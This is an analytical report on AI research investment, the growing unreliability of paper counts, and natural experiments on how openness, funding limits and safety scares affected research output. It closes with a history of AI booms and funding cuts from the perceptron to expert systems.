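Investors always pay for expected future profits, but they had much more evidence to go on in 2025 than just after ChatGPT's release. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and had opened as a free service, so investment in chatbots was based almost entirely on expectation, as was much investment in earlier AI booms. By 2025, AI products had sales and large numbers of users. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of organisations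 now use AI. It also found that leading AI companies were reaching substantial revenue much faster than companies did in previous generations of technology.

The investment totals don't show what each company was earning when it raised the money, so they can't be split neatly into investment based on existing revenue and investment based on expected revenue. Expected revenue probably accounts for most of the total, because a company whose sales already covered its plans would have little need to raise billions from outside investors. The capital spending of the largest technology companies is harder to classify. They can pay for data centres partly out of profits from advertising, online shopping and older software, but spending those profits on AI is still a bet on what AI will earn.

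Private investment figures also leave out government money. The United States attracted 23 times as much private investment as China in 2025, but Stanford HAI warns that this comparison understates Chinese spending. Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Governments may spend this money as much from fear of falling behind another country as from excitement about a product.

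OpenAI's account of its own progress suggests that investments take years to improve models. If so, much of the money raised in 2025 has not yet had its full effect.

### Why paper counts have become less reliable

Until recently, a doubling of papers in a field usually meant that many more people were working in it, but AI tools have made paper counts a less reliable sign of that growth.

The increase in papers is clearest at arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that researchers post before or instead of formal publication. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled over the first eight years, then almost doubled again in the next two. Boboris says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase and that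 submissions per author are rising sharply.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that scientists who began using language models to draft their papers produced 24% to 89% more of them, depending on their field and background. Even an 89% increase would not by itself explain arXiv's growth, but the tools have improved since then. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper and that the use of language models has reversed this, which makes it harder to correct for quality by looking at the text.

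On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). An article in The Insider, a Russian news outlet, explains that a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A productive team can therefore divide its submissions among its members, which may be one reason the cap had little effect. The same article reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category have grown more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to other categories have doubled. Some of that difference surely reflects greater interest in AI, but AI researchers may also be the heaviest users of AI tools, so the sixfold rise in submissions is not a reliable measure of growth in AI research.

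Changes in arXiv's rules can distort the trend in the other direction. Before the cap, arXiv had tightened its moderation of computer science review articles and position papers, according to The Decoder. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, so later counts cover a narrower range of work than earlier ones.

Simple counting mistakes can also produce a false boom. In early 2026, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit thought that theoretical physics was seeing a flood of AI-written papers. His *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) reported an arXiv search in which January submissions in one branch of the subject were up 73% on a year earlier. A reader pointed out that the search might be using the date of each paper's last revision. The rise was 13% when papers were counted by original submission date.

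Author counts, like paper counts, are hard to compare across years. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, analyzed statements of who did what in 117,211 *PLOS ONE* articles. After ChatGPT's release, fewer members of each team took part in any given task, and each person did a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in newly formed teams. A six-author paper from 2025 may therefore represent a different amount of human work than a six-author paper from 2019.

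Some papers now involve hardly any human labour. The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* reports that OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics preprints at once on 6 October 2026. A count of mathematics papers that included them would show a burst of activity at a time when many young mathematicians were thinking of leaving.

### Young mathematicians who may leave

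AI successes in a field can discourage the people working in it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October. In the months before the survey, AI had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved a series of other open problems. In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months.

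Aaj Tak's Hindi news report on the survey, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, says that only 9% answered "more likely". It also says that 76.3% expected AI to make permanent academic jobs harder to get, and about as many felt less motivated to do research. In the written answers, one respondent worried that universities would buy AI access instead of hiring postdocs. Another did not enjoy using as much AI as possible to do mathematics, and might prefer to leave.

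Brandenberger and colleagues say that the survey did not collect data rigorously. It spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with strong feelings. It also recorded intentions, and nobody yet knows how many of these people will go. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so opinions may have changed since.

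Other evidence is less gloomy. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed at a congress in July 2026 were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. But they included established professors, who have less to fear from a bad job market, and the interviews took place before AI's results of August and September.

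Intentions can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists, conducted soon after the US government began changing its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Mathematicians in the United States may share some of these worries, although the mathematics survey asked about a much more recent change.

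AI research need not slow down when mathematicians leave mathematics, and it may speed up if they join AI companies. One person in the survey was considering a move into AI safety research. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In such cases, a success in AI moves a researcher from mathematics to AI, though not necessarily to work that makes AI more capable.

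### From counts to pace

The counts show clearly when attention moved and what it moved to, but estimating any effect on pace requires much stronger assumptions. Language-model papers rose about elevenfold between 2022 and 2025. A very generous assumption is that research labour rose just as much. With λ at 0.5 and methods supplying 40% of overall progress, as before, methods would then advance about 3.3 times as fast and the best systems would improve nearly twice as fast.

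OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, but this was probably because of reinforcement learning rather than a larger field. Their pretraining loss kept falling at its old rate during the surge in papers. Companies also do much of their work in private and don't publish it at conferences, so the elevenfold rise in papers may be a poor measure of how many people were improving the best models.

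## Natural experiments on openness, funding limits and safety scares

A natural experiment is an event, not arranged by researchers, that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. Economists have applied difference-in-differences to such events to study the release of an open-weight AI model, a limit on funding for stem cell research, and safety scares over medical scanners and implants. These studies all measured how much research activity changed and for how long, not how fast the best AI systems improve.

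### Programmers' activity after LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta gave researchers the weights of its basic LLaMA model, which they could retrain for their own purposes. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) asked whether this release produced extra research or only led people to swap one model for another. Papers appear too slowly to show what changed in a particular week, so Habibi used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records each user's "contributions", such as changing code, reviewing others' changes or reporting a fault.

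Over 21 weeks, Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had worked on code for papers about language models with about 4,800 people who had worked on 20 popular projects outside AI. Other AI researchers would have made a poor comparison group, because language models were changing their work too. Habibi also left out Meta employees.

In the week after the release, the language-model researchers contributed less than before, probably because they were trying out the new model. Their activity then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. The main estimate, which leaves out the first week, is a rise of about 120% relative to the other programmers. Estimates using different methods and time spans range from 40% to 140%.

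These percentages probably exaggerate the increase in work. Habibi averaged each person's percentage change, so going from one contribution in the two months before the release to five in the two months after counts as a 400% rise, the same as going from 50 to 250. Habibi chose this measure to keep a few very active users from dominating the result, but it can give nearly inactive users too much influence. When Habibi counted contributions directly, the rise was about 0.8 per person per week. A related model gave a figure of 1.13. If that is a ratio, as its margin of error suggests, the rise was only 13%.

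If λ (the exponent that links research labour to progress) is 0.5 and better methods supply 40% of progress, as in the earlier examples, 120% more research would speed up a field by about 19%, and 13% more would speed it up by about 2.5%.

The two groups' activity was also following somewhat different trends before the release, which weakens the comparison. Allowing each group its own straight-line trend moved the main estimate only from 120% to 134%, and reweighting the comparison group to match the earlier pattern gave a similar result. But ChatGPT had come out less than three months before the release, and a straight-line trend can't capture a surge of interest that is still accelerating.

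The way Habibi selected people may add to the problem. Habibi found them through a list of papers downloaded in January 2024, so the group may include people who started working on language models only during 2023. Their activity would probably have risen that year with or without LLaMA. Habibi acknowledges that the data don't support strong causal claims, partly because they don't record who used the model.

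### Excitement or access

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 18 days after LLaMA. To exclude GPT-4's effect, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily figures that stopped the day before its release, and found a smaller but still clear rise.

Daily figures show no further jump after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 attracted enormous attention, but OpenAI kept its weights private. Access to the weights therefore looks like a better explanation for the rise after LLaMA than excitement alone, which should have produced a rise after GPT-4 too. The difference between universities and companies also fits this explanation, because people at companies were more likely to have a strong model at work already. In public projects, academics made clearly more code changes after LLaMA, while the increase among company researchers was too small to distinguish from chance.

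This evidence is inconclusive because much of the rise in activity after LLaMA's release also came after GPT-4's. If GPT-4 also raised activity gradually over several weeks, its effect would be indistinguishable from LLaMA's. Access and excitement are also hard to separate, since people download a model because they have heard it is good.

Simple counts of LLaMA's popularity are less informative because they have no comparison group. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring AI companies to release small open models, lists about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper and more than 60 safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA. Some of these researchers might have done much the same work with another model.

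The same difficulty affects the evidence on DeepSeek's R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) draws on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models. After the R1 release, use of both open and closed models surged, with open models gaining market share. Demand for AI chips did not fall. But the whole market was growing quickly, so the figures don't show how much of the growth R1 caused.

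Companies are also less willing to openly release the models that would help outsiders most. Habibi looked at 86 language models and their scores on a broad knowledge test marked out of 100. For every ten points a model scored above the best open model, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Open releases may therefore help other researchers catch up more than they advance the frontier.

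### A limit on stem cell funding

The best-known natural experiment on restraint concerns human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Many people objected because obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos.

In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict private or state money. No federal grants had gone to this research before, so the policy was in one sense generous. But scientists had expected more after the previous administration invited grant proposals. Mouse cells had also contaminated most of the approved lines.

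Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. They treated these citations as a sign of research building on the original discoveries, and sorted the citing papers by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

A fall in the American share might have reflected the growth of science in other countries, so Furman and colleagues needed a comparison field. They chose RNA interference, a process that scientists use to switch off chosen genes. Its breakthrough also came in the United States in 1998, biologists considered it about as important, and it had spread to other countries at a similar rate before 2001. No special policy applied to it. Laboratories did not normally work in both fields because their methods were so different, so stem cell researchers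 were unlikely to respond to the policy by switching to RNA interference.

Research on adult or animal stem cells would have been a worse comparison, although it looks like a closer match, because researchers could easily switch to it. When Furman and colleagues tried it, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003, possibly because the policy had changed that field too.

With RNA interference as the comparison, they put American stem cell research 35% to 40% below its expected level overall. The shortfall changed a good deal over time:

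| Period | American shortfall |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |

By 2007, American output was no longer statistically distinguishable from its expected level. If expected output were the same each year, the shortfalls over seven years would add up to nearly three years of lost work. Output returned to about the expected level but did not rise above it, so the data show no sign that scientists later made up for the lost work.

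The fall in 2001 came too early for the August policy to have caused most of it, because a project takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues point instead to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election. The new administration put all grant proposals for this research on hold while it reviewed the policy. If they are right, the expectation of a limit caused much of the fall before the limit existed. But even that explanation requires a very fast reaction, and a study of 16 papers is open to chance variation.

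Citations also miss some research. If American scientists moved to new lines of work that didn't build on the 16 papers, the study would count their output as lost.

### Where the stem cell work went

The shortfall compares American output with foreign output, so research moving abroad could inflate it. If American and foreign scientists would otherwise each have published 100 follow-on papers, the shortfall would be 59% whether American output fell to 41 and foreign output stayed at 100, or American output stayed at 100 and foreign output rose to 244.

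The first case seems closer to the truth. Apart from the American shortfall, Furman and colleagues found no statistically clear change in stem cell research relative to RNA interference, so there is little sign of a surge abroad. American and foreign scientists had produced similar numbers of follow-on papers before 2001, so if foreign output was unaffected, the average American shortfall of 41% from 2002 to 2007 reduced world output in this line of research by about a fifth.

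Displacement mostly meant that American scientists found new funders and new partners. Output from the 25 leading American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions saw a larger average drop and never fully recovered. Papers coauthored by American and foreign scientists dropped in 2001 but not afterwards. Papers by Americans alone fell the most.

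Rich universities could raise private money for stem cell research. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists there had to keep donor-funded work physically separate from anything with federal funding, so several ran a second laboratory. State governments also helped, but the first to pay out research money, New Jersey, did so in December 2005, too late to explain the start of the recovery.

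The earlier displacement calculation assumed that 70% of restrained work moved at once. Here, researchers seem to have found other support for very little of the lost work in the first two years. On average, about half had returned between 2004 and 2007, when the shortfall was 29% instead of 59%. A limit that people can get around may therefore still slow a field for several years, because raising money, building laboratories and finding partners take time.

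### Overdoses from CT scanners

A CT scanner combines X-ray images from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. Staff had set up the scanner wrongly. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The share of patients who thought that CT scans could raise their lifetime risk of cancer was 3% in a 2002 survey and 25% in a 2010 survey.

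Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, used this scare to study how fear affects invention. Of the US patent office's narrow categories for X-ray and CT patents, eight covered ways to limit or control radiation or to detect faults, and 132 covered other features. Galasso and Luo compared the two groups from 2005 to 2015. After the scare, each safety category gained about 1.8 more patents a year than the 1.6 the comparison predicted, a rise of about 110%.

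Companies might have produced this result partly by moving engineers from other scanner features to safety. But patenting in the other scanner categories stayed level after 2009, which suggests this did not happen on a large scale. When Galasso and Luo used more distant comparison groups, such as ultrasound equipment and medical implants, the rise was 56% to 87%. It was 36% in the strictest version, which left out every company that patented in both groups.

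Companies also applied to sell about 30% more radiation-based diagnostic devices than expected, and applications that mentioned the radiation dose accounted for most of the increase.

Meanwhile, fear reduced the use of existing machines. Among Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, high-radiation procedures fell by about 20% relative to other kinds of scan and had not recovered by 2017. But fear also increased demand for safer scanners, and hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

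Some of the new safety features were simple, such as a warning when the dose passed a set limit. Another used a different method of turning X-ray data into images, which could cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about this method since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes per image, against 30 seconds for the usual one. Even the modern version was slower than the usual method, and radiologists at first found its images artificial and hard to read. Doctors had mainly wanted sharper and faster scans before the scare, but afterwards many were willing to give up some speed and image quality for safety.

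The timing weakens part of this account, because the two largest manufacturers, GE and Siemens, were already including the new method in products in 2010 and must have been developing it before the scare. Faster computers might have brought it back anyway. The patent evidence rests on only 234 safety patents, and the year-by-year difference became statistically clear only in 2013. Regulators were also pressing for change, but Galasso and Luo point out that the regulators asked only for the simpler features, such as warnings.

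### When fear redirects innovation and when it reduces it

Galasso and Luo explain the scanner result with a model in which every potential product has a level of quality and a level of risk. Quality covers everything customers want apart from safety, such as speed and sharp images. Science limits which combinations are possible, and companies develop the ones they expect to be profitable.

When customers become more afraid, they will pay more for safe products and less for risky ones, which shifts innovation towards safety. Companies drop some good but risky products that would have made money before, and start developing some safer but lower-quality products that nobody would previously have bought.

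Whether fear raises or lowers total innovation depends on how much safer the products could become. If existing scanners use ten times the radiation needed for a usable image, companies have a lot of room to improve, and their new spending on safety can exceed what they cut elsewhere. If scanners are already close to the lowest possible dose, companies can do little to make them safer, and fear mainly ends work on riskier products. The 90% reduction shows that the scanner makers had plenty of room to improve.

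The largest manufacturers benefited most. Safety patents rose by about 280% at the five biggest companies and 110% at smaller ones, relative to the comparison.

### Medical implants and frightened suppliers

Fear had the opposite effect on medical implants, as Galasso and Luo found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019). Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break apart. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

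DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers did the same. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers lost suppliers because of a fault in another company's jaw implant. In a survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with other medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had also led to many lawsuits, to separate the effect of the suppliers' withdrawal from the effect of the faulty products. After 1990, implant patenting was on average 36% below its expected level, and the effect was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990. Both small and large companies filed fewer patents, and the decline included both the most and the least valuable kinds of patent.

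Some companies may have moved their engineers from implants to other devices, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this explains at most 17% of the fall. Foreign companies, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States, saw a much smaller fall. There is little sign that they took over the missing work, though, because the number of British implant patents granted to applicants from outside the United States did not clearly change relative to patents for other devices.

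Suppliers' own research was unaffected. Patents on the plastics used in implants did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were a negligible part of the market for these materials.

In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits, and implant patenting returned to its old level relative to other devices four or five years later. Companies had also been finding new suppliers and signing stronger contracts, so the law may not be the only cause of the recovery. Patenting did not rise above its old level, which led Galasso and Luo to conclude that the missing inventions were lost, not just delayed. This is some evidence against the idea that a field quickly regains part of the time it loses to restraint.

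The scanner model doesn't cover this case well. Scanner makers could sell a safer product at a profit, but DuPont had almost nothing to gain from staying in the implant market, however safe implants became.

### Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors selling the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered soon after they ended.

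Companies that attract lawsuits may differ from others in ways that also affect their new products. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for changes in the risk of lawsuits that were unrelated to a company's research plans. For example, the US regulator had kept some fault reports for about 100 types of device out of its public database for 20 years, and whether such information was public affected how likely lawsuits were. They found the same general result when they used these differences in risk.

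The lawsuits did not reduce patenting or new products in other categories, even closely related ones. Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. Companies seem to have kept inventing while waiting to bring new products to market.

### Size, duration and cause

| Event | Change relative to the comparison group | How long it lasted | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
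| LLaMA release, 2023 | Programming activity up 40–140%, or perhaps 13% by total count | At least three months, when the data end | Access to the weights, perhaps with some excitement |
| Stem cell funding limit, 2001 | American follow-on research down 59% at its lowest | About six years | Loss of expected federal money |
| CT overdoses, 2009 | Safety patents up about 110%, high-radiation scans down about 20% | To the end of the data, in 2015 and 2017 | Demand for safer machines |
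| Lawsuits against implant suppliers, 1990 | Implant patents down 36% | 12 or 13 years | Suppliers leaving the market |
| Lawsuits against device makers, 1995–2020 | New products of the same type down about 40% | About seven years | Cost, distraction and legal uncertainty |

The table doesn't show that excitement has larger effects than fear. An increase can exceed 100% but a decrease can't, and the size of the increase after LLaMA depends heavily on how Habibi counted it. Three months of GitHub activity is also a poor measure of how much research a release produces over several years. The studies of fear followed their fields for much longer and found reductions that lasted for years. Most of these reductions ended after researchers found other money or the threat of lawsuits passed.

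### Which features carry over to AI

The stem cell case probably overstates what a limit on government funding would do to frontier AI. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and private donors could replace money on that scale. Frontier AI companies already rely mainly on private money, so cutting public grants would mostly affect universities. A limit on private spending or on compute would be harder to get around, because it would restrict the usual substitute for public money. But the recovery at leading universities suggests that if a limit could be avoided, the richest organisations would be the first to avoid it.

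AI developers, like scanner makers, have a lot of room to make their products safer, so in Galasso and Luo's model a scare should move research towards safety without necessarily reducing the total. But the patients who feared radiation were also the people it would harm, and hospitals had good reason to buy machines that reassured them. Some of the harm people fear from AI would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers someone attacks using AI. The attacker won't pay extra for a safer system, and other customers have little reason to unless the law makes them or the developer responsible for the harm.

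In Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo discuss how the implant case applies to AI. They note that many new technologies share the features that made implants vulnerable: risks that are hard to predict, small producers that could go bankrupt after an accident, and large suppliers that serve many other markets.

AI chip makers are unlikely to behave as DuPont did, because AI is a large part of their business. A company that sells access to a general AI model is more like DuPont. It may supply thousands of small firms that build products for medicine, law or robotics, and it may earn little from each. If courts held it responsible for a faulty medical product built on its model, it might refuse to serve medical firms. That would mean fewer medical AI products, but if the effect on the company's research were the same as at DuPont, its next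 general model would come out at about the same time.

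## Past booms in AI and the funding cuts that followed

The history of AI provides a longer test of excitement than any of these natural experiments. Excitement changed only the timing of research if the disappointment after each boom undid its gains, but the field may have gained overall if a boom left behind trained people, better machines or useful ideas.

### How promises become requirements

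Some sociologists study how expectations affect science, whether or not they turn out to be true. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente developed one influential account in the 1990s, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Funders pay for the work, and other people join in.
3. The promise becomes a requirement, because funders set targets and other organisations make plans that depend on it.
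4. If the technology misses those targets, funders may turn against the whole field, including the parts that were going well.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI has largely escaped the bust that usually follows a boom. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise now and investment can continue for much longer. Researchers don't agree on what AGI is or whether current methods can produce it, yet in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue it, the largest funding round for a private technology start-up at the time.

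People who think the expectations were justified can reply that AI companies also made claims that others could check. In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved as they got larger, and Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that ChatGPT's success supported this. In January 2025, Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. By late 2026, agents were helping Anthropic's staff produce far more code than before. Some forecasts of AGI also have dates. In 2011, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

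Belsunces Gonçalves analyses what AI leaders have said but doesn't measure how much investors were paying for AGI versus chatbots and coding tools. The idea of deep hype explains how excitement could last without results, but AI has produced results since 2020.

### The perceptron

In 1958, the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. According to The Conversation's *We’ve been here before*, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy predicted the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

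Rosenblatt's machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, part of a series on the history of AI in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. During training, it adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes.

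A perceptron with one layer of weights can't do some simple tasks. One example is taking two inputs, each on or off, and answering "yes" only when exactly one is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold be *t*.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0. The answer should be "no", so *t* can't be below 0.
- With one input on, the total is *a* or *b*. The answer should be "yes", so both *a* and *b* must be above *t*.
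- With both inputs on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is above 2*t* and therefore above *t*. The machine answers "yes" when it should answer "no".

No amount of training can fix this, but adding another layer of weights can. Researchers at the time had no good way to train a network with several layers.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They worked on symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules for a computer to follow, and competed with neural-network researchers for money. In an interview for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), Minsky said that neural-network researchers wanted money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had acted partly because they thought neural networks were wasting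 funding and research effort.

ARPA, the US military's research agency (later renamed DARPA), was a powerful sponsor of symbolic AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI.

Olazaran found that the crisis in neural-network research was well under way before *Perceptrons* came out, though people often blame the book for the field's collapse. Minsky had been making arguments like the book's at conferences since the late 1950s, so his criticism may still have contributed.

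Supporters of symbolic AI also made excessive promises, so such promises can't explain why money went to it instead of neural networks. In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks and built a symbolic robot called Shakey. In 1970, *Life* magazine published a wildly exaggerated description of the robot. The researchers complained about the article, but Olazaran thinks it helped them get funding.

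The perceptron had technical limits, and its results got worse as tasks got harder. But symbolic AI also had severe limits, and its sponsors still funded it for another two decades.

Some of the work survived, as engineers continued to study pattern recognition, often without calling it AI. Rosenblatt died in 1971, but his 1962 textbook inspired David Tank, a physics student who later became a leading AI researcher at Bell Labs, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

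### The Lighthill report

In 1971, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He had no expertise in AI, and he billed for 39 days' work. In his 1973 report, he supported research on industrial automation and on using computers to study the brain. He opposed funding the ambitious work between the two, which aimed at a general science of machine intelligence and included much of the research on robots.

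One of his reasons was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at every step, there are 10 billion possible sequences after ten steps. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Programs that did well on small test problems therefore often failed on realistic ones, and faster machines helped little. Many AI researchers came to accept this as a fundamental difficulty.

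*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report from the start. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, makes the stronger claim that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If so, hostility to one laboratory came before the general judgement about AI.

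Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, with Michie sidelined. A review that year recommended significant improvements to Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the university had fallen behind in some respects. Still, Edinburgh trained Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the revival of neural networks.

### Whether AI shrank in the 1970s

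*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats the usual account, in which Britain's Lighthill report and a similarly negative American one led to sharp funding cuts in both countries and the first AI winter. The *Communications of the ACM* series disputes this. Membership of the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an American-based society, doubled to 1,241 between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what were supposedly the worst years. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978.

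Joining a group costs much less than running a laboratory, so these figures can't rule out a fall in research spending, and they are weak evidence about Britain. Still, the National Research Council also found that DARPA's payments to the three leading American AI centres didn't fall much. However, DARPA's managers wanted more progress reports and more practical results. Congress had restricted military funding of basic research during the Vietnam War, so the pressure came partly from politics unrelated to AI's failures.

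DARPA's speech recognition programme is a clearer example of a funding cut. It began in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years, and its director planned to continue for another five. One system came close to meeting the programme's goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had decided in advance exactly how to test it. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency cancelled the second five years.

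James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition in the programme as students, moved to IBM, which was still paying for such research. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in 1984. In 1997 Dragon released a program that could transcribe continuous speech on an ordinary computer. The cut moved some of the work to industry for a while, but it's hard to tell how much it delayed progress, since the Bakers also had to wait for desktop computers to become fast enough.

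### The expert-systems boom

An expert system applies rules drawn from a specialist's knowledge, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". Engineers interview the specialist, write the rules, test them on real cases and correct the ones that lead to mistakes.

XCON, a well-known expert system, worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for each customer's computer. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

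Governments also put money into AI, partly from fear of Japan. In the early 1980s, Japan launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of AI-based computer that could understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems who co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, calls his campaign for public money hugely successful. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, Britain launched the Alvey programme, and European countries set up a joint programme, ESPRIT.

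In the American programme, DARPA promised Congress direct military uses, which it then had to deliver, and chose self-driving vehicles as a test. It assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better computers. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale warned that expectations were too high, and described a worst case in which the vehicles failed, Japan gave up and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were already calling this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

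At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned the vehicle project and then moved its computing research towards numerical calculation. Sales of AI products slumped, and investors stopped backing start-ups. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

### Why the boom failed

Expert systems gave unreliable answers just outside the area their rules covered, and they couldn't learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even some accurate systems were not very useful. Senator points out that diagnosis takes up only a small part of a doctor's work, so automating it saves little time.

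Excitement made the maintenance problem worse because the rush to hire AI specialists pushed up their wages, and few companies could afford to do what DEC did. Other causes had little to do with hype or the quality of the software. Cheaper general-purpose computers replaced the specialized machines that AI companies sold, and the US government was cutting its budget.

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold and disputed idea, and university researchers and start-ups turned them into products at about the same time as expert systems. They became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. A technology that customers can use can survive heavy promotion, so expert systems probably failed mainly because of their own faults. The promises made the decline steeper by attracting customers and funders who expected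 too much.

Expert systems remained in use after their reputation declined. Programmers built rules into databases and business software under other names, and a 1997 estimate put the number of standalone expert systems still in use at more than 12,000. DARPA's failed vehicle programme had paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University that later self-driving research built on. Most established professors stayed in AI, but a shortage of grants left fewer openings for students and young researchers. The slump did not reach South Korea, where AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

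### How neural networks returned

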